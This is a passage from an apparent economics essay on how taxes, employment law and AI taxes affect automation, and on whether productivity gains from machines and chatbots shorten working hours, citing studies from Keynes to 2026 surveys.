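It is less clear whether the extra machines reduce employment. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, who compared American counties that gained a lot from accelerated write-offs with counties that gained little. In the counties that gained more, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2%, with no change in wages. Firms that bought cheaper machines probably expanded and hired people to work with them, though some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of other counties. These results should somewhat ease fears that write-offs destroy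 jobs, but they also suggest that write-offs alone won't give people time off.

### Employer duties

Payroll tax is only one of the costs that law adds to employing people. Estlund reports that the predictable ones, which include compulsory insurance against injury and unemployment, can add 18% to 26% to a salary. At 18%, the $44,000 worker costs $51,920, and the machine is cheaper even with slower write-offs. Employers also face less predictable costs, such as lawsuits over discrimination or employees' mistakes. The investment banker Steven Berkenfeld, whom Estlund quotes, describes chief executives who ask whether they can automate a job, then whether they can outsource it or give it to a contractor, in that order, and hire an employee only as a last resort.

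These costs put labour lawyers in a difficult position. Many firms have moved jobs to contractors to avoid employment law, and reformers have tried to hold the firms responsible for those workers anyway. Uber, for example, might have to treat its drivers as employees. That would help the drivers as long as Uber needs them, but it would also give Uber a stronger reason to buy self-driving cars. Large rises in the minimum wage have the same drawback, but economists mostly agree that small ones do little harm to employment.

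Employers may not bear all of these costs. Many economists think workers pay for most compulsory benefits through lower wages, except where a minimum wage prevents it. If the worker in the example would have earned $47,366 without payroll tax, abolishing the tax would raise the salary to that amount and leave the firm's costs unchanged. Estlund considers the evidence mixed.

Estlund doesn't conclude that legislators should take away workers' rights. Only an employer can make a warehouse safe, refrain from discriminating or set reasonable hours, so the employer has to bear those costs. But the public could fund health insurance and paid family leave through taxes on income, wealth or consumption. Workers would keep their benefits, and firms would have less reason to replace workers with machines. Estlund expects the effect on automation to be modest.

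Public health insurance might appeal to people who want more leisure as well as to people who want to save jobs. An American employee who depends on a full-time job for health insurance cannot easily go down to three days a week. Public insurance would remove that obstacle, and it would also make the employee slightly cheaper compared with a machine.

### So-so automation and the American tax system

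Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that the American tax system has produced too much automation. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 reforms. More generous write-offs account for about half of this fall. The return of full expensing in 2025 has probably kept the gap between the two rates wide.

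Acemoglu and his co-authors then calculate what the tax rates should be. Governments do least damage when they put lower taxes on whatever shrinks most in response to tax. Labour and capital seem to respond to about the same degree, which by itself would suggest similar rates. But they also assume that frictions in the labour market keep employment too low, and they conclude that the tax rate should be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Moving to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%.

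Much of the argument rests on so-so automation, which replaces workers but hardly raises productivity. A firm goes on automating until the next machine would cost about as much as the worker, so the last few machines it buys save very little and still displace people. The $46,000 machine, for example, cuts the firm's costs by less than 3%. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, illustrates the idea with supermarket self-checkout, which on this theory takes work from cashiers without making anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out any useful work the cashiers do once they stop scanning groceries. That is a fair point about any single supermarket, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the cashiers find other work and how much they produce there.

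If legislators cannot change the main tax rates, Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend an automation tax of 10.15%. Firms would then replace a worker with a machine only where doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Unlike a general tax on capital, the automation tax would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. In the warehouse, a robot that picks items off shelves might be taxed, while a better forklift would not. Combining a slightly higher automation tax, of 12.9%, with a small cut in the general tax on capital would do better still, because firms would make fuller use of machines in the tasks they do well.

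Moving to the ideal tax rates would raise employment by 4%, but it would improve welfare only as much as a 0.38% rise in consumption would. The gain is small partly because the model subtracts the value of the time people give up when they work more.

Acemoglu and his co-authors count time away from work as a benefit, but still conclude that people work too little, because frictions keep some of them from getting jobs they want. Jauch's account of the output bias suggests instead that competition leads people to work more than they would choose. Both could be true of different people. A tax break for machines is likely to harm a cashier who cannot find work and do nothing for a manager who cannot get a four-day week.

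### Research subsidies

Research can make machines cheaper to produce, whereas a tax break only shifts part of their cost to taxpayers. In the example, the machine would cost less than the worker's wage even without a tax advantage if its price fell below about $191,300, a drop of just over 4%. Governments can help lower the price through grants, patents and tax relief. The American act of 2025 lets firms deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, immediately. For the previous three years, they had to spread the deduction over five years.

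Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that while engineers are developing machines to replace people, they are not developing tools that make people more productive. Legislators may therefore have reason to steer research away from automation even if they have set every tax correctly. Korinek and Juelfs also favour steering technology towards uses that raise demand for labour, for as long as people depend on wages.

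A legislature that values leisure could steer research towards automating the work people most want to be rid of. It could fund the development of machines that sort waste or clean sewers, and leave firms to develop better self-checkout tills. Public grants suit this purpose better than a general tax break because officials can choose the projects. However, officials may choose badly, and the people who now sort waste would still need another source of income.

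### Robot taxes

Economists' strong argument against any tax on machines goes back to work by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971. If a government can set its other taxes well, it should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then share out the proceeds. A robot tax would then make everyone poorer without achieving anything that an income tax could not do better. The arguments for robot taxes therefore depend on governments being unable to set those other taxes well.

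João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), assume that a government cannot set separate income taxes for people in routine jobs, which robots can do, and people in other jobs. In their model, a robot tax helps because it supports the wages of routine workers. Young people can train for other work but older routine workers cannot, so the best policy is to tax robots only until the present generation of routine workers retires.

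In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make fewer assumptions about how automation works and use evidence on how robots have affected people at different wage levels. They estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. A 3.7% tax would add about $1,700 a year to the cost of the $200,000 machine, enough for the worker to keep the job, but a 1% tax would add only $460. They also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. They think society should welcome technical progress even when governments have limited tax tools.

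Neither model gives a reason to tax robots heavily or forever. *Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, makes a stronger case for slowing automation temporarily. Displaced workers take time to move into new jobs, and most cannot borrow against their future wages. They lose income early, when they can least afford it, while many of the gains from automation come later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In the model, a government that cannot fully make up the lost income should slow automation until workers have moved, even if it does not care about inequality.

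This makes Estlund's concern about the pace of automation precise, but it also shows that the case for slowing automation depends heavily on other policies. A country that paid displaced workers most of their old wages while they retrained would have much less reason to slow automation. Good unemployment insurance may therefore do more to encourage automation than a tax break for machines.

Robot taxes also raise practical problems. Estlund reports that most economists scoff at the idea, partly because nobody can say exactly what a robot is. A tax on mechanical arms would miss software that records a warehouse's shipments. A tax on firms that dismiss people after automating would address job losses more directly, but *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, rates such taxes as hard to audit. A firm can say that it cut the jobs for some other reason.

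### Taxes on AI

Since 2025 the debate has moved from robots to AI. In the United States, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. The simplest thing to tax may be the token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models.

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in Congress. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell and 3% of their revenue from AI services (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar told DealBook, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the bill uses two measures so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would pay for public jobs.

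Suppose the warehouse could replace its $44,000 worker with an AI service costing $46,000 a year. If the AI company passed on all of a 3% tax, the service would cost $47,380, which is $14 more than the worker costs once payroll tax is included. The tax would therefore roughly cancel the advantage that payroll tax gives the software. It would make little difference to a service that did the same job for $5,000. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots, arguing that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

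Because the bill ties its tax to unemployment, it would leave automation almost alone when jobs were plentiful and slow it down when they were scarce, which is roughly in line with Beraja and Zorzi's argument. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis, and the tax would then rise too. The bill also treats lost work purely as a harm to be remedied with more work.

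Companies can run some AI models on their own computers without buying tokens. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that does this would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would have to find out what the company used the model for, and the same difficulty makes other automation levies hard to audit.

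*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) opposes taxing tokens, citing a critic's point that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be either far too high or negligible. This objection applies much less to a tax on a percentage of the tokens' value, which Casar proposes. The same critic would accept a tax of about 3% on revenue from AI models, and the bill includes a tax of this kind.

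A simulation in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that what governments tax matters more than the rate. Robots are easy to tax because owners cannot hide them or quickly move them abroad. But competition drives the return on robots down to an ordinary level, while the lasting profits go to the companies that own the AI. A robot tax would therefore be easy to collect but raise little revenue. This result depends on the model's assumption about how profits are divided between robots and AI. The paper also urges governments to treat AI software separately from the chips and robots it runs on.

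Some economists now think that a tax on AI could be worthwhile even in a well-designed tax system. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, as when an accountant thinks of retraining as a plumber. According to the paper, this could happen soon. Like the research on robot taxes, the paper deals with how to share income and keep people in suitable jobs, and does not count a shorter working week as a benefit in itself.

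### Jobs reserved for people

Law can also require that a human do a job. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so attendants fill drivers' tanks. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Other rules keep people in jobs without being intended to. Estlund mentions concerns about traffic safety, which may delay self-driving vehicles and so preserve driving jobs for a time.

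Korinek uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep for humans even though machines could do it more cheaply. Korinek and Suh (2024) give priests and judges as examples in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can. They treat work as many small tasks and assume that machines take them over in order of difficulty. In their model, wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive, but fall once machines can do so many of the tasks that labour is no longer scarce.

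In the main AGI scenario, machines can do everything within twenty years. The economy grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, and wages collapse. Enough "nostalgic" jobs, which people prefer humans to do even when machines can, could prevent the collapse by keeping human labour scarce. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but as machines kept improving, society would give up a growing share of what it could have produced.

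That lost output should especially trouble people who want more leisure, since it could have supported people who work less. The case for such limits is strongest if governments can't or won't redistribute the gains from automation. If they can, a country might let the machines produce more, pay the workers more than they would have earned under the limits, and still have something left over.

People want a human to do some nostalgic jobs, so not all of these jobs are disguised subsidies. They may want a human judge because they think only another person has the standing to send them to prison. They may also prefer a human priest or barman, in which case no law is needed. Petrol attendants are harder to defend this way. Drivers pay the attendant's wages at the pump, and the attendant spends the day on work that most drivers elsewhere do for themselves. Paying the attendant the same money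 to do something else, or nothing, would cost drivers no more and free the attendant's time. The attendant might still prefer the job, but then the ban on self-service is a way of providing employment and has to be defended as one. Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments have reason to encourage work if it produces wider benefits, such as social ties or political stability, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them. They suspect that society could find better ways to provide these benefits in the long run.

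### Limits on dismissal

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace an employee with AI. A technology firm in Hangzhou automated the job of a worker named Zhou and offered him another one, with a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. When Zhou refused, the firm dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports. That is about twelve months' pay at his original salary. Zhou asked for more, and won in arbitration and then in two courts.

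Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which it was based. The firm argued that AI was such a change, but the courts disagreed. Caixin Global (2026) describes a similar case in Beijing, in which a worker named Liu lost a job collecting data by hand. The reasoning was that adopting AI is a company's deliberate choice, unlike an unforeseeable event. Employers should first try to retrain workers or move them to a reasonable alternative. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the penalty in one such case was double the statutory severance pay.

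These rulings let firms automate but make them pay for part of the harm to the person who loses the job, which discourages automation that saves very little. Suppose the American employer in the example had to pay $44,000, a year's salary, to dismiss the worker. At 8%, that money costs at least $3,520 a year, which raises the machine's yearly cost to at least $49,520. The firm would then keep the worker, though it would still automate if the machine cost half as much.

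Severance rules also have a large gap, because a firm that replaces a retiring worker with a machine owes nobody compensation. A young person who would have applied for the job gets neither the job nor the compensation, and may never know that the job existed. AI has so far affected American employment mainly through weak hiring, which severance rules do not address. They could even make it worse, because a firm that expects to automate a job in two years will hesitate to hire someone it cannot cheaply dismiss. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, reports that Chinese workers remain vulnerable, as the economy is weak and the country's leaders want firms to adopt AI.

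Estlund notes that German law lets employees negotiate with management over labour-saving technology before the firm decides, a right that American workers do not have. If the five warehouse clerks had this right, they could agree to the new software on condition that the firm dismissed nobody and shortened everyone's week. Or they might ask for more money and keep the forty-hour week.

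## Whether higher productivity shortens working hours

People whose work becomes more productive, such as clerks bargaining over new software, can earn as much as before in fewer hours, earn more in the same hours, or take some extra pay and some extra free time. The argument for encouraging automation depends on people taking a good part of the gain as free time.

### Two effects of higher pay

A rise in hourly pay has two opposite effects on working hours. People tend to work less because they are richer and want more free time (the income effect), but they also tend to work more because each hour of work pays more (the substitution effect). A nurse whose pay doubles can more easily afford to drop a shift, but loses twice as much pay by dropping it.

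A simple model shows when each effect wins. Suppose a person's well-being depends on weekly consumption, c, and weekly hours of work, h, according to a formula that the economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed in 1981:

U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψh^(1+1/φ)/(1+1/φ)

The first term is the benefit of consumption and the second is the burden of work. The number σ (sigma) measures how fast extra money loses its value as a person gets richer, and φ (phi) measures how readily the person changes hours when pay changes but the value of extra money stays the same. The number ψ (psi) sets how burdensome work is overall. The person lives entirely on wages and saves nothing, so c = wh, where w is the hourly wage.

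A person in this model keeps adding hours until the pay for one more hour is worth exactly the effort. That hour buys w of extra consumption, each unit of which is worth c^(−σ), and it costs ψh^(1/φ) in effort:

w × c^(−σ) = ψh^(1/φ)

Replacing c with wh and solving for h shows that a 1% rise in the wage changes hours by about (1−σ)/(σ+1/φ) per cent, a figure economists call an elasticity. If σ is 1, the income and substitution effects cancel out and hours stay the same at any wage. If σ is above 1, the income effect is larger and hours fall as the wage rises.

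If σ = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the elasticity is −1/7. Suppose the wage of someone who works 40 hours a week doubles. If they kept working 40 hours, their consumption would double too, and an extra dollar would be worth only about 35% as much to them as before. The last hour would bring in twice as many dollars, but its pay would be worth only about 71% as much as before, too little to justify the effort. They therefore cut back until the last hour's pay is just worth the effort again, at about 36 hours. Their consumption is then about 81% higher than before the raise, so they have taken most of the gain as money.

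On these assumptions, the same person would not choose a 15-hour week until the wage was about 960 times as high, because 40/15 to the seventh power is about 960. The answer depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Weekly hours after the wage doubles | Rise in the wage needed for a 15-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 | None is enough, because hours rise |
| 1 | 40 | None is enough, because hours stay the same |
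| 1.5 | 36 | 960-fold |
| 2 | 34 | 51-fold |
| 3 | 30 | 12-fold |

The choice of φ matters less. With σ at 1.5, a doubling of the wage would shorten the week to about 36 hours if φ is 0.5 and about 35 if φ is 1.

In the same model, if automation halves the wage of a person with a σ of 1.5, they work about 44 hours a week instead of 40 because they need the money more. Automation can therefore lengthen the working week of people whose wages it lowers, provided they can find the extra work.

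### Income from outside work

People receive dividends, rents and government payments however long they work. This money has an income effect but no substitution effect, because the wage given up for an hour off stays the same. In the model, with σ at 1.5 and the wage unchanged, an outside income worth a quarter of the person's old pay cuts the week from 40 hours to 36, the same reduction as doubling the wage. An outside income equal to all of the old pay cuts it to about 27 hours. With σ at 1, where higher wages do not change hours, the smaller outside income still cuts the week to about 37 hours.

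The effect of automation on working hours therefore depends heavily on how people receive the gains. If a machine doubles what a clerk produces and the firm doubles the clerk's wage, the clerk will want slightly more time off. If the clerk instead receives part of the gain as a dividend, the same amount of money will make the clerk want much more time off. If all of the gain goes to shareholders who already work little, hardly anyone's working week will get shorter. Experiments with cash transfers can test how far people behave this way.

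The model also assumes that people choose their own hours, which workers in jobs with a fixed week cannot do.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected people to trade money for time much more readily than this. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit, but he thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on other things. In terms of the model, he expected σ to be high.

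Keynes thought the habit of work ran so deep that nearly everyone would need some work to be content. He suggested three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to share the remaining jobs as widely as possible. He did not base the figure on a calculation of how many hours people would choose to work.

The forecast required faster productivity growth than it seems to. The economist Benjamin Friedman puts the average American full-time week in 1930 at 47 hours (*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, 2015). If hourly output rose eightfold and the week fell to fifteen hours, each worker would produce only about two and a half times as much per week. For living standards to rise eightfold as well, hourly output would have to rise about 25-fold.

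Friedman calculated that American output per person was on course to have risen eightfold by 2029, but the average working week was still 38.5 hours in 2012. The model's result is closer to this than Keynes's prediction was. If σ is 1.5, an eightfold rise in the wage shortens the week from 47 hours to about 35. For the model to produce fifteen hours, σ would have to be about 4.7, which means that doubling someone's consumption would make an extra dollar worth about a twenty-fifth of what it was.

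### Hours since 1870

Keynes was right that working hours would fall. By common estimates, workers in the industrial countries averaged nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and American workers now average about 1,800, a fall of about a third of 1% a year.

*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) reports that working hours fell at much the same pace in other records. Across 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, hours worked per head of population fell by 0.46% a year on average, although many of the earliest figures are extrapolations. In a wider set of countries after the Second World War, they fell by about 0.34% a year. Longer schooling explains little of the decline. In the United States, time spent on education rose by less than two hours a week per person between 1900 and 2005.

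Boppart and Krusell estimate how strongly hours respond to productivity using round figures of 2% annual growth in productivity and a 0.4% annual fall in hours. These imply an elasticity of about −0.2, so doubling productivity would cut a 40-hour week to about 35 hours. In the model above, with φ at 0.5, that elasticity corresponds to a σ of 1.75. They also cite a study of American households by Jonathan Heathcote, Kjetil Storesletten and Giovanni Violante, whose estimates imply an elasticity of −0.18.

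At this rate a 15-hour week is nearly 250 years away. If AI raised wages by 10% a year, the same elasticity would cut the week from 40 hours to 15 in about 50 years. But that estimate assumes wages keep up with output, and in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario output soars while wages collapse.

The long decline in working hours does not prove that higher pay caused it, because unions campaigned for the eight-hour day and legislatures limited working time over the same period. Boppart and Krusell regard such institutions as responses to what people wanted as they became richer, because hours have fallen too steadily, in too many countries, for local politics to explain the decline. This is plausible for a century-long average, but less helpful for any one country over the decade or two that legislators usually have to plan for. People may well want shorter hours as they get richer, but employers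 and laws help to decide whether they get them.

### Why the American week stopped shrinking

Friedman reports that the American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It then stayed about the same for four decades, while output per person kept rising. Boppart and Krusell use data from employers, in which hours per worker kept falling after 1970, but only by about 0.2% a year. Employers' records count each job separately, so people with two part-time jobs lower the average.

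Working hours per adult hardly changed in the United States between 1950 and 2013. Each worker's hours fell, but far more women took paid jobs, which made up for the decline. Such a shift can happen only once, so Boppart and Krusell treat the United States as an exception and expect its hours to fall again if productivity keeps growing.

Friedman's main explanation for the halt is inequality. Output per person grew quickly, but most Americans received little of the gain, so the income effect gave them little reason to work less. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year after that. Hourly pay for workers below supervisor level, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but had slipped to $20.13 by 2013.

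The model fits this explanation fairly well. If the median family's income kept growing at its average rate from 1947 to 2012, it would rise about three and a half times in a century. If wages rose by that much, a σ of 1.5 would bring the 47-hour week of 1930 down to about 39 hours, close to the actual figure. The match is partly luck, because a family's income also depends on how many of its members have jobs.

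Inequality cannot be the full explanation, however. Friedman notes that it has widened in nearly all rich countries, and hours in many of them kept falling for longer than in the United States. If inequality were the full explanation, well-paid Americans, whose incomes did grow, should also have cut their hours the most. Many economists believe that people on high wages work longer than others, which would count against both Friedman's explanation and the model. But the evidence is unsettled, and Heathcote and his co-authors found the opposite once they allowed for age and changes over time.

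Friedman adds that people now need more money to live an ordinary life. They get used to each new comfort and compare themselves with their neighbours. Some goods also become necessities as other people buy them. A household can do without a dishwasher, but a person without a telephone is cut off once nearly everyone else has one. Cars have become necessities in the same way in cities that grew up around them. A small pay rise may then go entirely on keeping up, with nothing left over for time off.

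Work has also become less unpleasant, which may make people more willing to work long hours. In 1870 nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and now only about 1% are. But as Friedman points out, people had been moving from farms and dangerous factories to offices long before the 1970s, so this does not explain why the working week stopped shrinking when it did.

The economists Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson attribute the gap in working hours between America and Europe to taxes. In their account, rising taxes in Europe weakened the substitution effect by reducing what people kept from an extra hour of work, while the American tax cuts of the 1980s strengthened it. Boppart and Krusell think the timing roughly fits, since American hours seem to have been falling before those cuts.

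All of these explanations assume that workers largely get the hours they want. The economist Juliet Schor, in *The Overworked American* (1991), argued that employers have their own reasons to prefer long hours. One is the fixed cost of each employee, which Jauch also mentions. If the warehouse pays $8,000 a year for each clerk's health insurance, employing five clerks for 32 hours a week instead of four for 40 adds $8,000 to its annual costs for the same total hours. If the clerks are on salaries, the firm also pays nothing for an extra hour. People who earn a lot from one employer also have more to lose if they are dismissed, so they are easier to manage.

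Schor thought employers therefore pass on productivity gains as money, which workers get used to spending. After a few years they have bigger mortgages and would find it hard to give up the income, so they say they are content with their hours. On this account, surveys showing that people prefer pay to time off partly reflect what employers have offered in the past. These incentives would reinforce Jauch's output bias.

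Schor also claimed that the average employed American worked about a month more in 1987 than in 1969. That is doubtful, because the time-use surveys that Boppart and Krusell report show that Americans' working hours fell after the war. The argument about employers' incentives does not depend on Schor's claim. Canada poses more of a problem for the part of the argument about health insurance, because it has had public health insurance for decades, yet its hours per adult have been about as flat as America's.

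Inequality and employers' incentives probably both matter, and they call for different policies. Giving ordinary workers a larger share of what they produce would shorten the week a little, without any law on hours, if low pay growth is the main obstacle. But if the main obstacle is employers' incentives, workers could become much richer and still have no way to ask for shorter hours.

### Working hours since ChatGPT

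The release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 gave millions of office workers a chatbot that could speed up their work. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found that people in the most affected occupations then worked longer. They used diaries from 2004 to 2023 from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did the previous day.

For the period around ChatGPT's release, they ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, then compared how hours changed between 2022 and 2023 in more and less exposed occupations. Moving from an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking to one three-quarters of the way up was associated with an extra 3.75 hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. They count sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day as leisure. They found no such effect in occupations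 that already averaged 45 hours a week or more.

This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all occupations equally, and the diaries are probably more accurate than people's memory of a typical week. But the diaries do not record who used AI. The result would also be the same if hours had fallen in the less exposed occupations. Other changes to office jobs in 2023, such as employers calling people back to the office, could produce the same pattern.

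The size of the effect is also hard to believe, since 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of the average working week in the sample. If a third of the people in the more exposed occupations had used ChatGPT regularly in 2023, each would have had to work over eleven more hours a week to raise the average by that much.

The figures are smaller over the whole period from 2004 to 2023. The same step up a broader ranking of exposure to AI was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation only with itself over time. The second estimate is more believable because it removes permanent differences between occupations, such as those between analysts and barbers. But it still relies on a measure of each job's exposure to AI patents, not on whether anyone used the technology.

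Jiang and colleagues also looked at why hours might rise. Wages were higher in jobs where AI mostly helps people instead of replacing them, as one would expect if the substitution effect were raising hours. During the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where employers could use AI to monitor staff. The increase was also larger where workers had little bargaining power and where firms faced strong competition. Employers and customers probably took most of the gain there, so workers had little extra income to let them take more time off.

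Danish evidence suggests that chatbots have barely changed working hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, and matched their answers about chatbot use to monthly government records up to December 2024. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out a change of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. For hours, that is about 45 minutes of Denmark's usual 37-hour week. *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, which presents the same research, adds that the result holds for heavy users and for people who say they gained a lot from the tools.

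This is the best evidence so far that chatbots have not shortened the official working week. It is weaker evidence about how long or how hard people work, because someone who answers emails with a chatbot at ten in the evening, or who finishes at three and reads the news until five, may have the same recorded hours as before. Jiang and colleagues may therefore still be right about unpaid overtime. Denmark also has stronger unions than the United States, so Danish employers may find it harder to lengthen the working day.

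### Time saved on tasks

*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that Americans who used generative AI at work thought it had saved them 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. Their later figures, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, cover all workers, including those who do not use it. The saving rose from 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, or about 45 minutes of a 34.4-hour week. These figures are workers' own estimates of the time they save on tasks, and do not measure what they do with that time.

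For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked separately about total hours at work and hours spent working, excluding breaks and idle time. They also asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much each person produced. People who had used AI for work in the previous week reported saving 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over the whole workforce. On a 40-hour week, that is about an hour and a half for a user and half an hour for the average worker.

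About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. People with less experience saved more. Data analysis and problem-solving sped up most, by nearly 12%, but a few tasks, such as handling customers' complaints, took longer.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as slack, meaning time at work spent not working. Their main evidence is that people who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Those who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even among people whose output had changed by the same amount. This would make sense if many employees have a fixed amount of work and ease off when a chatbot helps them do it.

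But the evidence for slack is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The share of time at work that users spent on slack rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, which is roughly a third of the time they said they had saved. The near-zero correlation shows only that users who saved more time did not tend to report larger gains in output, which could be true even if everyone produced more. And 36% of users said that their output had *fallen*, a surprising result that raises doubts about how well people could answer the question. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that people think they get through tasks faster, and is much weaker evidence of how they used the time they saved.

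Employees at one American technology company seem to have filled the time AI saved them with more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the 200-person firm for eight months. Ye watched people work, attended their meetings and did more than forty interviews. She told Laura Counts, a writer for the university's business school, that AI had made work more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that colleagues would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They had fewer real breaks because they sent prompts to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs going at once, for instance by leaving AI agents running while they reviewed code.

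Managers often had not asked for the extra work. People enjoyed the sense of momentum while using the tools, but looking back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off from work. Ye fears a vicious circle in which people do more because they can, managers come to expect it, and the extra effort becomes standard.

A study like this is useful for showing how something happens, because the researcher sees the lunchtime prompts that payroll records miss, but it cannot show how common the pattern is. It had no comparison group without AI, and people who choose to work at a small technology company may be unusually keen to try new tools. Jiang and colleagues left the technology industry out of their main results, so the two studies cover different workers. It is also unclear whether the excitement wears off or the longer days become permanent.

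The Korean and American workers may have responded differently because they had different kinds of jobs. A clerk with a fixed pile of forms can finish early and relax, while a programmer with an endless list of possible improvements can always start another one. Jobs like the programmer's could partly explain ActivTrak's finding that AI users work longer days.

### Why slack is not a shorter day

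Slack has some value, because someone who does the same work with less effort may go home less tired. Suh and Oh are right that productivity statistics would miss this. But slack is not free time, because the person is still at work and the employer still controls the hours.

Saving time at work can make the week easier without making it shorter. Suppose software saves a warehouse clerk an hour and a half a week, and the clerk spends it chatting and looking at a phone in the stockroom. The clerk cannot use that time to collect a child from school, go swimming or sing in a choir. It probably comes in pieces of a few minutes, and the clerk may have to look busy when the supervisor walks past. If the clerk could take the hour and a half off on Friday afternoon instead, they could leave at half past three rather than five.

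Slack is also insecure, because a manager who discovers that the work takes less time can add more of it or hire fewer people. Suh and Oh expect that firms will need to redesign jobs and reward performance to turn the time saved into output, which would remove the slack. Monitoring software makes this easier by showing managers when people are idle. The clerk therefore has good reason to keep quiet about how much time the new software saves, but then cannot ask to go home early.

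Slack becomes leisure only if the employer lets people leave when they have finished, at the same pay and without giving them more to do. Individual workers can rarely get this by asking, since a manager may take the request as proof that they have too little work. In four-day-week trials, employers promise this to everyone in advance, so people can look for ways to save time without risking their pay or jobs.

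## Laws that shorten working hours for everyone

Few employers shorten the week voluntarily, but a legislature can make them all do it at once. Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, gives a simple argument for this. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work people now do. Either 60% of people work full time and the rest have no job, or everyone works 60% of the old hours, a three-day week. The total hours are the same, but most people would call the first outcome a catastrophe and the second wonderful. Tabarrok therefore thinks a great deal depends on how a country distributes the work, and he suggests an "AI dividend" and more holidays.

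American working hours have fallen since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. Americans also spend longer in school and retirement and live longer, so Tabarrok estimates that paid work now takes up about 10% of a lifetime, down from 30%. But that change took a century and a half, and a country that had to make it in twenty years would have far less time to retrain people and renegotiate their pay.

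### Why employers prefer to dismiss people

Tabarrok calls the two cases the same "to a first approximation", but employers have reasons to care about the difference. Suppose 100 people in a town each work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, and their employers spend another $8,000 a year on each of them for things like health insurance. Machines then cut the work the town needs from 4,000 hours a week to 2,400.

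| | 60 people, 40 hours | 100 people, 24 hours, same hourly pay | 100 people, 24 hours, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $25 | $25 | $41.67 |
| Weekly pay per person | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Employers' weekly wage bill | $60,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Weekly fixed costs | $9,231 | $15,385 | $15,385 |
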